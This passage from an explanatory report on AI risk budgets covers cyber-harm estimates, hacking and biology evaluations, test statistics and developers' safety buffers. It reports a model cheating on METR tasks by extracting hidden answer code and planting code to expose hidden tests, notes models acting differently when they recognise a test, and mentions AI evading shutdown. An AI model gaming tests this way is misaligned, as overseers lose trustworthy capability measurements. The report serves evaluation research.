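The researchers then multiply the harm by an exposure factor for each release condition, which is 1 for public access. They guess that freely downloadable weights would double the harm, to about $136 billion. A public service with stronger safety filters would reduce it to $39 billion, and a service open only to vetted customers would reduce it to about $0.3 billion.

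The limit of $1 billion comes from California's definition of catastrophe. Dividing it by $67.9 billion gives 1.5 percent, so safeguards would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5 percent of what a public service gives them. This calculation solves the three-way relation for the control indicator, which is the protection required when the tolerance is $1 billion and the risk indicator is Mythos Preview's level of skill.

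### How much of the example holds up

The precise figures aren't reliable, as Anterola and colleagues acknowledge. They chose the inputs without an expert survey and used single values where Murray and colleagues would use ranges. They also chose the baseline figures for the ten kinds of attack to add up to $500 billion, which is Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti's estimate of the world's yearly cybercrime losses. The large share from phishing and other common crime is therefore an assumption.

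The $500 billion figure has a 90 percent interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Every result scales with it, so the added harm could be anywhere from $13.6 billion to $135.8 billion. The permitted exposure would then be about 7 percent of public access at the low end of that range and 0.7 percent at the high end, so the same safeguard could pass easily or fail badly depending on which figure is used.

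The calculation also assumes that defensive AI prevents no harm, although a model that finds software flaws for criminals can also find them for the people who repair software. Defensive AI is probably most useful against phishing and common malware, which account for most of the estimated harm. If it prevented half of the harm in the first four rows of the table, the total would fall to $43.1 billion, or to $18.25 billion if it prevented all of it.

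Other choices make the total too low. For example, the researchers apply AI's higher success rates only to the added attacks, which assumes that existing criminals would not become more successful by using the same model. Applying those rates to the existing attacks in the first six rows as well would raise the total to about $164 billion.

The conclusion that public access would add more than $1 billion a year in harm holds across the whole range for the baseline. Even with the lowest baseline and defenders neutralising all the common crime, the added harm is $3.65 billion. The conclusion can still fail if the success rate against large firms is well below the 60 percent assumed, which comes from a simulated network. Multiplying the probabilities of the separate steps of such an attack, with values borrowed from the cyber study, gives only 8.4 percent. At that rate, with the lowest baseline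 and perfect defence against common crime, the added harm is about $0.55 billion.

The conclusion is also less dramatic than it sounds, because $1 billion is only 0.2 percent of $500 billion. California's figure is for damage from a single incident, whereas most of the $67.9 billion comes from millions of small crimes. A society might refuse to accept such an increase in ordinary crime, but its tolerance for ordinary crime would be separate from its tolerance for catastrophes, and a developer should not count both kinds of harm against the same budget.

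The conclusion about vetted access is less well supported. Its $0.3 billion figure depends on guesses about how much of the danger a company can remove by excluding criminals, from 99.9 percent for amateurs to 91 percent for states. Only an audit could confirm these guesses, by measuring how often impostors pass identity checks, how often jailbreaks succeed, and how easily thieves could take over accounts or steal the model's weights.

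### The Last Ones, and a tripwire for hacking

The 60 percent comes from The Last Ones, a test by Folkerts and colleagues in which an AI agent attacks a simulated corporate network. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the agent's goal as stealing sensitive data from a protected internal database. To reach the database, the agent must explore the network, exploit flaws, steal credentials and move between machines. The attack has 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones so testers can measure partial progress. The agent has a standard set of hacking tools and may use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes.

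Anterola and colleagues prefer this test to Cybench because it covers a whole attack and because no model had mastered it. Cybench was no longer an option because the best models scored about 93 percent on it by mid-2026. The cyber study had chosen it less than a year earlier, partly because models were far from mastering it. A tripwire tied to a particular test can become obsolete that quickly, and replacing it means asking the experts again.

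They propose a minimum rule for all developers. If a model completes the full attack even once, within 100 million tokens and in a fixed number of runs agreed beforehand, the developer must strengthen its safeguards. They would state the rule as a confidence interval that excludes zero, but a single success meets that condition. Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten runs, and no model released before 2026 had completed it.

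The tripwire is "any completion" rather than a figure such as 5 percent because a developer would have to justify choosing 5 percent, while a change from never succeeding to sometimes succeeding is hard to dispute. The token allowance is fixed because models do better with more computing. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59 percent, with no sign of levelling off, so a developer that chose its own allowance could stay under the tripwire by testing with fewer tokens. The fixed allowance makes results comparable, but attackers may use more tokens than it permits.

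Above this minimum, the researchers would add stricter tripwires for finding flaws in real software without help and for breaking into well-defended targets. They would keep these separate because a model may be far ahead at exploiting flaws but only slightly ahead at finding them.

None of these tripwires comes from the dollar calculation, which is awkward for a risk budget. Anterola and colleagues say that the minimum would stand even if the harm estimates changed. By their own figures, a model that never completed The Last Ones would still add $49.9 billion a year if it gave the same help with phishing and other common crime. If the tolerance were $1 billion, the tripwire would have to come much earlier and measure help with fraud. Completing The Last Ones is a good sign that a model has reached a new stage of hacking ability, and several observers could agree on whether it had happened,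 but it is not evidence that the risk has just reached a limit.

### Why the method gives no number for biological weapons

The formula has the same three terms for biology, with harm measured in casualties, but analysts have no observations for any of them. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare in modern times that the yearly number of attempts is effectively zero. Nobody has observed how often such a project succeeds from start to finish, and the casualties are hypothetical. Experts can refine their guesses, but they have no record to check them against, whereas wrong estimates about cybercrime can eventually be corrected with data.

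Another difficulty is that a model's effect on the chance of a successful biological attack depends on which stage it helps with. Some stages depend mainly on information, which language models supply easily, while others depend on materials and on laboratory skill that people acquire by practice. Suppose an attacker has a 50 percent chance of completing an information stage and a 1 percent chance of completing a laboratory stage, or 0.5 percent overall. A model that made the first stage certain would only double the total, to 1 percent, while one that raised the second to 10 percent would multiply the total by ten, to 5 percent.

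Most tests, however, measure the information stages, where the best models already score near the maximum. Anterola and colleagues found no test that covers the whole process, that outsiders can repeat and that the best models don't already nearly max out. The closest are Anthropic's trials, which compare people working with and without a model's help. Participants scored 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 times as high with Claude Opus 4.5, just below the doubling that Anthropic had set beforehand as a warning sign. Testers then judged the next model, Opus 4.6, slightly less helpful. The samples were small and the published figures had no margins of error, so the rise and the fall may both be due to chance.

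The hard stages offer some reassurance for now, but experts dispute how much. An attacker who can choose between several ways of completing a stage has a better chance of success than the estimate for any one of them. Automated laboratories and specialised design software may also let attackers use information where they now need skill.

Anterola and colleagues therefore describe a tripwire that somebody could build later. It would trigger only if, on a cautious reading of the experts' estimates, a model multiplied the chance of success by more than a set factor, perhaps two, and the increase came from the hard stages. Estimates for those stages don't exist yet, though SaferAI is working on the problem with a European group of researchers.

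Even then, the result would be a ratio, such as a doubling of the chance that an attack succeeds. A developer can act on that finding, but it can't calculate how much of a budget of 3 in 10,000 the increase uses unless it knows what the chance was before.

### How three developers word their thresholds

Without agreed numbers, developers have written their tripwires in words. The table shows the versions that Anterola and colleagues compared in July 2026. OpenAI was working on a replacement for its framework in August 2026, so its wording may change.

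| Framework | Cyber threshold | Biological threshold (Anthropic's also covers chemical weapons) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.2 (April 2026) | None | Lower: "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use such weapons. Upper: the same for stronger groups, such as expert-backed teams, with damage far beyond that of COVID-19 |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 (September 2025) | Enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" | Enough help to "low to medium resourced actors" to cause additional expected harm on the same scale |
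| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025) | High: automates whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", or the discovery and use of valuable flaws. Critical: the level OpenAI later assigned to Astra | High: "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices in creating known threats. Critical: helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the technical work without people |

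The largest gap is Anthropic's missing cyber threshold. An earlier version of its policy described the worrying ability but said the exact threshold and safeguards were not yet clear, and the company dropped the category in February 2026. Two months later, OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High and introduced extra safeguards. Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones, and Anterola and colleagues judged that it also met OpenAI's definition of High, but no cyber clause in Anthropic's policy required a response.

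OpenAI and Google DeepMind describe similar cyber dangers, but OpenAI's threshold is a limit on capability, while Google DeepMind's is closer to a limit on risk. Applying Google DeepMind's threshold means estimating the harm, with all the difficulties of the $67.9 billion example, and the framework gives no figure for "severe". The same model could reach OpenAI's threshold without reaching Google DeepMind's.

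The comparison point also varies. For biology, OpenAI measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021, while Google DeepMind's cyber threshold compares against a world without generative AI. Both baselines stay fixed as models improve, so a developer can't justify a dangerous model by saying last year's was nearly as dangerous.

The lower biological thresholds are the most alike, since all three concern people with limited expertise or resources. That makes a common standard easier to imagine, but similarly worded thresholds can still lead to different decisions. Anthropic's policy no longer specifies which test results would show that a model has crossed a biological threshold. Instead, Anthropic asks for a compelling argument that the model doesn't significantly raise the likelihood of individuals or small teams causing catastrophic harm.

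In its April 2026 safety assessment of Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic said it was hard to be confident whether a model passes the lower threshold. It conceded that "many models already" give significant help if the upper threshold's wording is taken literally. It still concluded that Opus 4.7 had not crossed that threshold, because a literal reading did not match the risks the policy was meant to address, and said it would probably revise the wording.

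## Measuring how close a model is

The hypothetical developer's model solved 45 hacking tasks against a tripwire of 60, and its testers thought it might have been able to solve five more. Real testers can be off by far more if they run a test too few times, give the model too little computing power to show what it can do, or use a test that the best models have almost mastered. Even an accurate score can be a poor guide to the harm a model could cause.

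### Few runs

An AI agent can take most of a day to attack a simulated network, so testers often run this test only about ten times. If a model succeeds in 2 of 10 runs, its observed success rate is 20 percent, but the exact 95 percent confidence interval for its true rate runs from about 3 percent to 56 percent. Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate at least 95 times in 100.

Intervals this wide make it hard to rank two models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran both Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a corporate network. Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). The intervals are 26 to 88 percent for Mythos Preview and 7 to 65 percent for GPT-5.5,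 so the gap could easily be luck. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that an earlier version of Mythos Preview also completed 3 of 10 attempts, so the apparent improvement between versions could be luck too.

A model that fails a task in every test run may still be able to do it. If its true success rate is r, the chance that it fails ten times in a row is (1 − r)¹⁰, which falls to 5 percent when r is about 26 percent. Ten failures in ten runs therefore rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only success rates above about 26 percent. At the same confidence level, testers need 59 runs without a success to rule out a rate of 5 percent, and 299 to rule out 1 percent.

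The minimum tripwire for hacking that Anterola and colleagues propose requires the lower end of the confidence interval to be above zero. A single success always meets that condition, so the rule does not prevent acting on one lucky run. The exact lower limit is about 0.25 percent for 1 success in 10 attempts, and it is still above zero for 1 in 1,000.

Whether the rule triggers therefore depends heavily on the number of runs. A model with a true rate of 1 percent has about a 10 percent chance of triggering it in ten runs and a 63 percent chance in a hundred. This is a good reason to agree on the number of runs beforehand.

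A developer that wanted to guard against lucky successes could instead act only when the lower limit exceeds 5 percent. With ten runs, that takes 3 successes. But a model with a true success rate of 20 percent would get fewer than 3 successes in about two thirds of such tests, so the developer would avoid some false alarms but miss many real dangers. For severe risks, acting on any success is sensible because a false alarm causes some delay, while a miss could put a dangerous model on sale. However, the rule should not be mistaken for a test of statistical significance.

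### Weak elicitation

More runs don't help if every run is too short. Results on The Last Ones were still improving at 100 million tokens, and no model that AISI tested could complete the attack with fewer than 30 million, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*. A tester who stopped every run at 10 million would have recorded no completions. After 59 such runs, the tester could have claimed with 95 percent confidence that the true completion rate was below 5 percent, but the claim would have held only for attackers who also stopped at 10 million tokens.

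AISI looked for the same effect on seven sets of tests. Models solved about 8 percent of its hacking tasks only when they had more than 10 million tokens, and some of those tasks took 50 million. Success rates on software engineering tasks rose by about 25 percent between 1 million and 10 million tokens. But on a set of medical tasks, every model stopped improving within the standard allowance. AISI thinks extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running code or trying out an attack. If so, weak elicitation is a bigger problem for tripwires on hacking than for tripwires that rely on written questions.

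Testers can detect this error by plotting the score against the number of tokens. If the curve is still rising when the allowance runs out, the score is only a lower bound on what the model can do. Longer tasks need much larger allowances. AISI estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a human expert a minute, millions for one that takes an hour and billions for one that takes a week. But the curve can flatten before the allowance runs out. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, in November 2025, it allowed 32 million tokens per attempt and saw only modest gains beyond 5 million.

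The software that connects a model to its tools can matter as much as the tokens. Using its own software, METR estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take people about 2 hours 40 minutes. With OpenAI's software, Codex, the estimate fell to tasks that take people less than an hour. METR could not use exactly the same tasks for both, so the comparison was imperfect. Still, a tester who used only the developer's software might have seen less than half of the model's ability.

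Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is, and so further from a tripwire. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, which can make a score misleading in ways that are hard to detect.

### Saturated tests

A test is saturated when the best models solve nearly everything in it. A saturated test can still show that a model is above a certain level, but not how far above. It therefore can't measure headroom, which depends on an upper limit for the model's capability.

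AISI's main set of hacking tasks reached this point in spring 2026. Its longest task takes a human expert 12 hours, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved the longest tasks nearly every time, even when limited to 2.5 million tokens. Without that limit, they would have succeeded too often for AISI to calculate the task length at which they start to fail.

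AISI's simulated networks went unsolved for only a little longer. By May, Mythos Preview had completed both The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system that no model had completed before. AISI then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with no deliberate route in for an attacker. It predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in. But on 1 December it announced that GPT-6.2 Astra had succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6 Astra had succeeded in every run it completed, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

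None of these models had an intermediate result. If a developer had set a tripwire at completing Zero Energy and tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it would have recorded zero completions and learned very little about whether the next model would succeed. In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) recommend measuring ability both at the dangerous level and within a margin of it, so that testers can follow a model's progress. The nine milestones in The Last Ones partly serve this purpose.

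A wide range in the estimate is a common sign of saturation. For example, the *Think Fast* tasks measure how long a problem a model can solve without writing out its reasoning. GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of them, so *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* could only narrow the model's time horizon to between 8 minutes and an hour, with 15 to 40 minutes most likely.

Faults in the test also matter more as the number of unsolved tasks shrinks. When METR reviewed the failures of an early version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it found seven tasks that were ambiguous or assumed tools the model didn't have. Removing them raised the estimate of the model's ability by 28 percent. METR had examined only failures, so this correction could hardly have lowered the estimate, but it shows how a model can appear to have reached its limit when its remaining failures come from faults in the test.

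### GPT-5.6 Sol against a 40-hour tripwire

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how several of these errors combine. METR measures a model's time horizon with more than a hundred software tasks. It rates each task's difficulty by its length, meaning how long the task takes a skilled person. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, testers run a model six times on each task and fit a curve relating its success rate to task length. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50 percent success rate.

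Suppose a developer sets a tripwire at a horizon of 40 hours, about a working week. The figure is only an illustration. Time horizons have tended to grow by doubling, so it makes sense to count the headroom in doublings:

headroom = log₂(tripwire ÷ measured horizon)

A model with a 10-hour horizon would be two doublings short of 40 hours.

Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others it planted code in its trial submissions to reveal the hidden tests. METR (2026) calculated the horizon in three ways, and the table compares each with the 40-hour tripwire. A minus sign means the model is already past the tripwire.

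| How METR treats cheating | Horizon | 95% interval | Headroom, in doublings | Headroom across the interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 1.8 | 3.0 to 0 |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | −0.8 | 1.6 to −8.2 |
| As success | over 270 hours | not given | below −2.7 | not given |

By the standard method, Sol was 1.8 doublings below the tripwire, or about seven months away if horizons double every four months. But the top of the interval was exactly at the tripwire, so METR could not have been confident of any margin. The other two methods both put Sol's horizon above 40 hours.

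None of the three ways to count these attempts is clearly right. Counting them as failures underrates a model that could have done the tasks honestly, and counting them as successes overrates one that couldn't. Leaving them out left METR with no data on several informative long tasks, and the upper limit rose to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

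Gekker and colleagues argue that experts should agree on a threshold when they design a test, so that they don't debate it when the results come in. A tripwire based on time horizons would need a rule on cheating, and the best rule is probably to close the loophole and run the task again. Seven months earlier, few people would have thought such a rule important, because counting cheating as success raised the estimated time horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max only from about 2 hours 40 minutes to 3 hours 50 minutes.

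The developer would also have to specify the set of tasks and the success rate the tripwire uses. When METR (2026) introduced a new set of tasks in January, its time-horizon estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent, or 0.6 of a doubling. The success rate makes a larger difference. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours for 50 percent success and about 70 minutes for 80 percent. The model would be less than two doublings from a 40-hour tripwire on the first measure and about five on the second.

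METR could not have reliably measured a 40-hour horizon in June, because it considered any value above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it had. Its later update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks of about a working week. If that second-hand figure is right, Astra is roughly at the illustrative tripwire.

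In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR considered two possible steps towards disaster: AI systems making AI researchers more than ten times as fast, and AI systems acquiring resources and evading shutdown. METR judged that a model with a 20-hour horizon would still fall short of what either requires. So 20 hours is a level that METR considered safe for those two dangers, which is different from a tripwire. Sol's 11.3 hours is below that level, but the top of Sol's interval is twice as high.

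METR therefore based its verdict on Sol on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend. Together these suggested that Sol was not far ahead of existing models, so METR concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. That judgement is reasonable, but an argument from the trend is weakest when a model breaks the trend, which is when a developer most needs a tripwire to work.

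### From test scores to harm

Even a perfect score measures performance on a test, and attackers face different conditions. Zero Energy had automated protection on its computers, but nobody was watching the network and AISI had switched off some of Windows' built-in defences. A fault in a router also let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. These weaknesses made the attack easier than it should have been. But better tools, a larger budget or a human guide might have improved the results. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* reports that AISI called the results "a floor, not a ceiling". That fairly describes the models' ability on this network, but they could succeed less often against a company with an alert security team.

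For AI research, there is more evidence that tests exaggerate what models can do. METR's November update included tasks that call for judgement. In one, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data that OpenAI and Google released about their own use of AI to argue that models handle much shorter tasks in real work than in METR's tests. He thinks test designers favour tasks that a computer can mark, which leaves out much of the mess of real projects. If he is right, a developer that relied on time horizons would overestimate how close its models are to automating research. It could correct for this only if the gap between tests and real work stayed constant, and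 Naam finds that the gap is growing.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested the link directly in biology. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the best language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five laboratory tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged their samples didn't know which group each person was in.

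The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2 percent) did so, compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6 percent). The models had done better than experts on written biology tests, but they gave novices no visible advantage on this measure.

But nine successes are too few for a precise estimate. Novices' success rate with the models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95 percent interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial therefore can't exclude a doubling, which Anthropic had once set as a warning sign for its own trials.

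Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8 percent without the models and 40.4 percent with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By a standard formula, a trial with an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6.6 to 13.2 percent would need roughly 300 people in each group, about four times as many as this one had.

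Other results from the trial suggest that the models did help a little. The group that used them did better on four of the five tasks, and a larger share of its members completed each of 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. After seeing the data, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that the language models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This is probably the best summary of the evidence, though an analysis chosen afterwards is less trustworthy than one planned in advance.

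The trial also suggests why written tests can mislead. Experts write the test questions in technical language, but a novice may not know what to ask and may not notice when an answer is wrong. The models often gave participants incorrect DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. Four in ten people in the language-model group never uploaded a picture of their work for a model to examine.

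The trial may understate the danger, because newer models and more practised users might do better, and trained scientists may get far more out of a model than novices do. Hong and colleagues say that their results may not be suitable as an estimate of the worst case. The trial may also overstate the danger, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and simplified tasks, while an attacker would have to find the materials and carry out the whole project. It is good evidence that a high score on a written test does not mean a novice can do the work, but weak evidence of how capable current models are.

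### From "has crossed" to "cannot be ruled out"

These errors make it much easier to show that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. A single success can prove that a model can do something, but failures only lower the highest plausible success rate. A developer that waits for proof of danger may therefore not act until the danger is well established, which is a large part of why developers have started to act when they cannot rule an ability out. OpenAI did so with Astra, and Anthropic requires a compelling argument against danger for the same reason.

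The same data can lead to opposite decisions under the two standards. Suppose a developer had set a tripwire at doubling novices' chance of success in the laboratory. The trial would not have triggered it if the developer required proof of a doubling, but would have if the developer required evidence against one. METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic now improves its models is another example. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the figure as about twice the earlier pace, though it could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. With that range, it would be unclear whether a tripwire set at twice the earlier pace had been crossed.

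The choice also affects a developer's incentive to test well. A developer that acts only on proof of danger benefits from poor tests, because a model that nobody has examined closely has no proven dangers. Requiring the developer to rule the danger out is a strong argument for the stricter standard, because poor tests then count against it and it has a reason to pay for better ones. However, the stricter standard will also restrict some harmless models, and Gekker and colleagues warn that tests which are too strict can lose people's trust by the time a real danger appears.

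In a risk budget, ruling out means counting the highest risk that the tests have not excluded against the budget. Suppose the hypothetical developer has 3 in 10,000 left in its budget for its next model. Its analysts think that a model that always completed a certain attack would add 10 in 10,000 to the yearly risk, and that this added risk is proportional to the success rate. The table shows how much risk would count against the budget under each approach, using the highest success rate consistent with the test runs at 95 percent confidence.

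| Test result | Charge at the observed rate | Charge at the highest rate not excluded | Left in the budget after the higher charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 successes in 10 | 0 | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| 0 successes in 59 | 0 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 1 success in 10 | 1.0 | 3.9 | −0.9 |

*Risks are in 10,000ths per year.*

After ten failures in ten runs, the developer would have to use most of its remaining risk budget on a model that had never completed the attack. Another 49 failures would return 2.1 of the 2.6 points to the budget. At $168 each, the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy, all 59 runs would cost about $10,000. Failed runs might cost more, because a model that keeps trying uses its whole allowance, but the total would still be small for a large developer. Repeating the novice trial with four times as many people would be far more expensive, so a budget of this kind would be a greater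 burden when testing for biological risks than for hacking.

Adding up the higher charges can overstate the total. If three models each failed ten times, their charges would add up to 7.8 points. But all three probably weren't unlucky at once, and if the runs are independent, the 95 percent limit for the three together is only about 2.9 points. That smaller total only accounts for chance, not for errors the models share. If the token allowance was too low for one model, for example, it was probably too low for all of them. METR also notes that the errors in its time horizons are highly correlated between models, because much of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks. With errors like these, the developer can't count on overestimates for some models to cancel out underestimates for others.

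"Cannot be ruled out" also needs a number, because without one the tripwire would apply to every model, even harmless ones. A workable version would state a success rate, a confidence level and the test conditions, for example "we will act unless we can exclude a 5 percent success rate with 95 percent confidence, at 100 million tokens per run". Observers could then check whether a developer had met that commitment.

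Even this wording fails once the best models pass the test regularly, because every new model would then meet the tripwire. The developer would need a harder test to distinguish between them. Until it had one, it would have to assume that a new model has the ability and show that its safeguards keep the risk within the budget.

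## Safety buffers and compute limits

A developer that assumes the highest risk its test has not excluded is protected against errors in the test, but not against later gains in capability. Users find better prompts, engineers connect the model to new tools, training continues, and the next test may be months away. A safety buffer has to cover both errors in the test and any capability gained before the developer can act on the next test's results.

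### How much growth to allow for

Suppose a developer tests its models every three months and needs two months to install stronger safeguards after a bad result. In the worst case, a model only just passes one test, fails the next, and runs for another two months under the old safeguards. The gap is then five months. If the ability grows by doubling, it will have grown over that time by a factor of

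growth = 2^(gap ÷ doubling time)

The doubling time is uncertain. The time horizons METR measured doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, but its January 2026 figures gave a doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024, and later estimates are close to four months. The table shows the measured horizon at which the developer would have to act under each of these doubling times, given the illustrative 40-hour tripwire.

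| Doubling time | Growth in five months | Act at, if the test is exact | Act at, with an error as large as Sol's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.6 times | 24.4 hours | 6.9 hours |
| 4 months | 2.4 times | 16.8 hours | 4.8 hours |
| 89 days | 3.3 times | 12.2 hours | 3.5 hours |

The last column assumes that the true horizon could be about 3.5 times the measured one. That is the ratio of the upper limit to the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR put at 11.3 hours by its standard method, with an upper limit of 40 hours.

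With an exact test, a reading of 11.3 hours would have required no action at any of the three growth rates, but given the actual measurement error, the developer should have acted at 6.9 hours even if growth was slow. At the four-month rate, growth uses up 1.25 doublings of headroom and measurement error uses up 1.8, so a more precise test would help this developer more than more frequent testing. Multiplying the two factors is cautious, because the true horizon will rarely be at the top of its interval. But the developer can't discount growth in the same way, since it expects it to happen.

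The developer can also shorten the gap by testing monthly, which cuts it to three months and the growth at the four-month rate to 1.7 times. It can get the same result by keeping the three-month schedule and promising to stop training as soon as a model fails. However, pausing training does not stop customers from improving the prompts and tools they use with a model already on sale.

If better protection against theft takes a year to build, the gap is 15 months, and the models' horizon grows more than 13-fold in that time. The developer would have to start work when the horizon was about three hours, before allowing for measurement error. A buffer in the test score is impractical for safeguards this slow, so the developer has to start based on a forecast.

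The rule also works only for measures that grow roughly exponentially. A score out of 100 can't keep doubling, and results on a test of a complete attack can go from no successes to success on every attempt in one generation of models, as they did on Zero Energy between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

### Anthropic's buffer in effective compute

Anthropic once had a numerical safety buffer, which the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023) expressed in effective compute, roughly the computation a model would have needed if training methods had not improved. If a new method halves the computation needed for a given performance, a run of 10²⁵ operations with that method counts as 2 × 10²⁵. Anthropic planned to track effective compute through the model's measured performance, for example its error in predicting text outside its training data.

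The company promised to test for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during training runs. It would also test every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools. It aimed to design tests that would trigger while a model was still a factor of six short of the dangerous level.

If the dangerous level is 600 units of effective compute, a sixfold buffer means the tests trigger at 100. A model tested at 99 units passes. The next test comes at 396 units, four times as much, and the model fails it while the dangerous level is still about 1.5 times higher. Anthropic made the buffer larger than the test interval so that training could safely continue while the tests ran. If the model failed and the safeguards for the next level were not ready, the company would pause training. If the model had already exceeded the dangerous level, Anthropic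 would lock down access to the weights and consider deleting them.

These factors can be converted into months using a footnote in a later version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 2.2, 2025). The company estimated there that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. It multiplied 4.2-fold yearly growth in computation by 2.8 for better algorithms and, informally, by 3 for improvements made after training. At that pace, a factor of six lasts six months and the final factor of 1.5 lasts about six weeks. Growth over a five-month gap would use up a factor of 4.4, leaving a factor of less than 1.4 to cover all errors in the tests.

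The sixfold buffer was hard to put into practice. To make a test trigger that early, Anthropic had to know where the danger began and how a model with a sixth of the necessary effective compute would score. In an October 2024 review, the company found that the tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the buffer, and that it had relied on observation and rough predictions there (Anthropic, 2026). It also found that its latest round of tests had finished three days late, and that some tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques such as letting the model reason step by step. Anthropic judged the added risk minimal because capabilities were still rising fairly smoothly with scale, but it accepted that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

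Version 2.0, published the same month, removed the sixfold figure. Anthropic explained that the science of testing was not mature enough to predict precisely how large a buffer should be. It also extended the calendar interval between tests from three months to six, because the shorter interval had pushed its teams to favour frequent tests over thorough ones.

| Version | What prompts an assessment | Buffer |
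|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months | Sixfold in effective compute |
| 2.0 to 2.2 (October 2024 to May 2025) | A fourfold increase, or six months of accumulated improvements after training | No figure; an argument that the model is far enough from the threshold |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | A report on all public models every three to six months; a separate analysis for a "significantly more capable" one | No figure |

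Under version 2, Anthropic had to argue that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold without surprising advances in the techniques available to a moderately resourced group. The argument had to allow for improvements that thieves or customers might make to the model in the months after the test, although Anthropic conceded that these were very hard to estimate. Testers also had to forecast informally how much the results would improve before the next full round of testing. If a model was only just below a threshold, the official in charge of the policy could allow less than the usual fourfold increase before the new safeguards were in place.

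For automated AI research, Anthropic kept a different kind of buffer. It would treat a model as safely below the thresholds, and skip the full tests, unless the model could do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. These easier tasks are simple to check, but nobody knows how many months will pass between models managing them and models reaching the thresholds.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) no longer uses the fourfold interval either. The company now publishes a risk report every three to six months. It adds a separate analysis when it releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. It also adds one within 30 days of concluding that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or runaway research.

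Anthropic had good reason to drop the sixfold buffer, because nobody could show whether a given test provided it. The test interval was easier to check. Anthropic could measure a fourfold increase at least roughly, and the public knows that a round of tests was three days late only because the policy named a date. Version 2 was probably the best compromise of the three versions, because it used a number to decide when to test and an argument to judge how much safety margin remained.

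### Early-warning alerts at Google DeepMind

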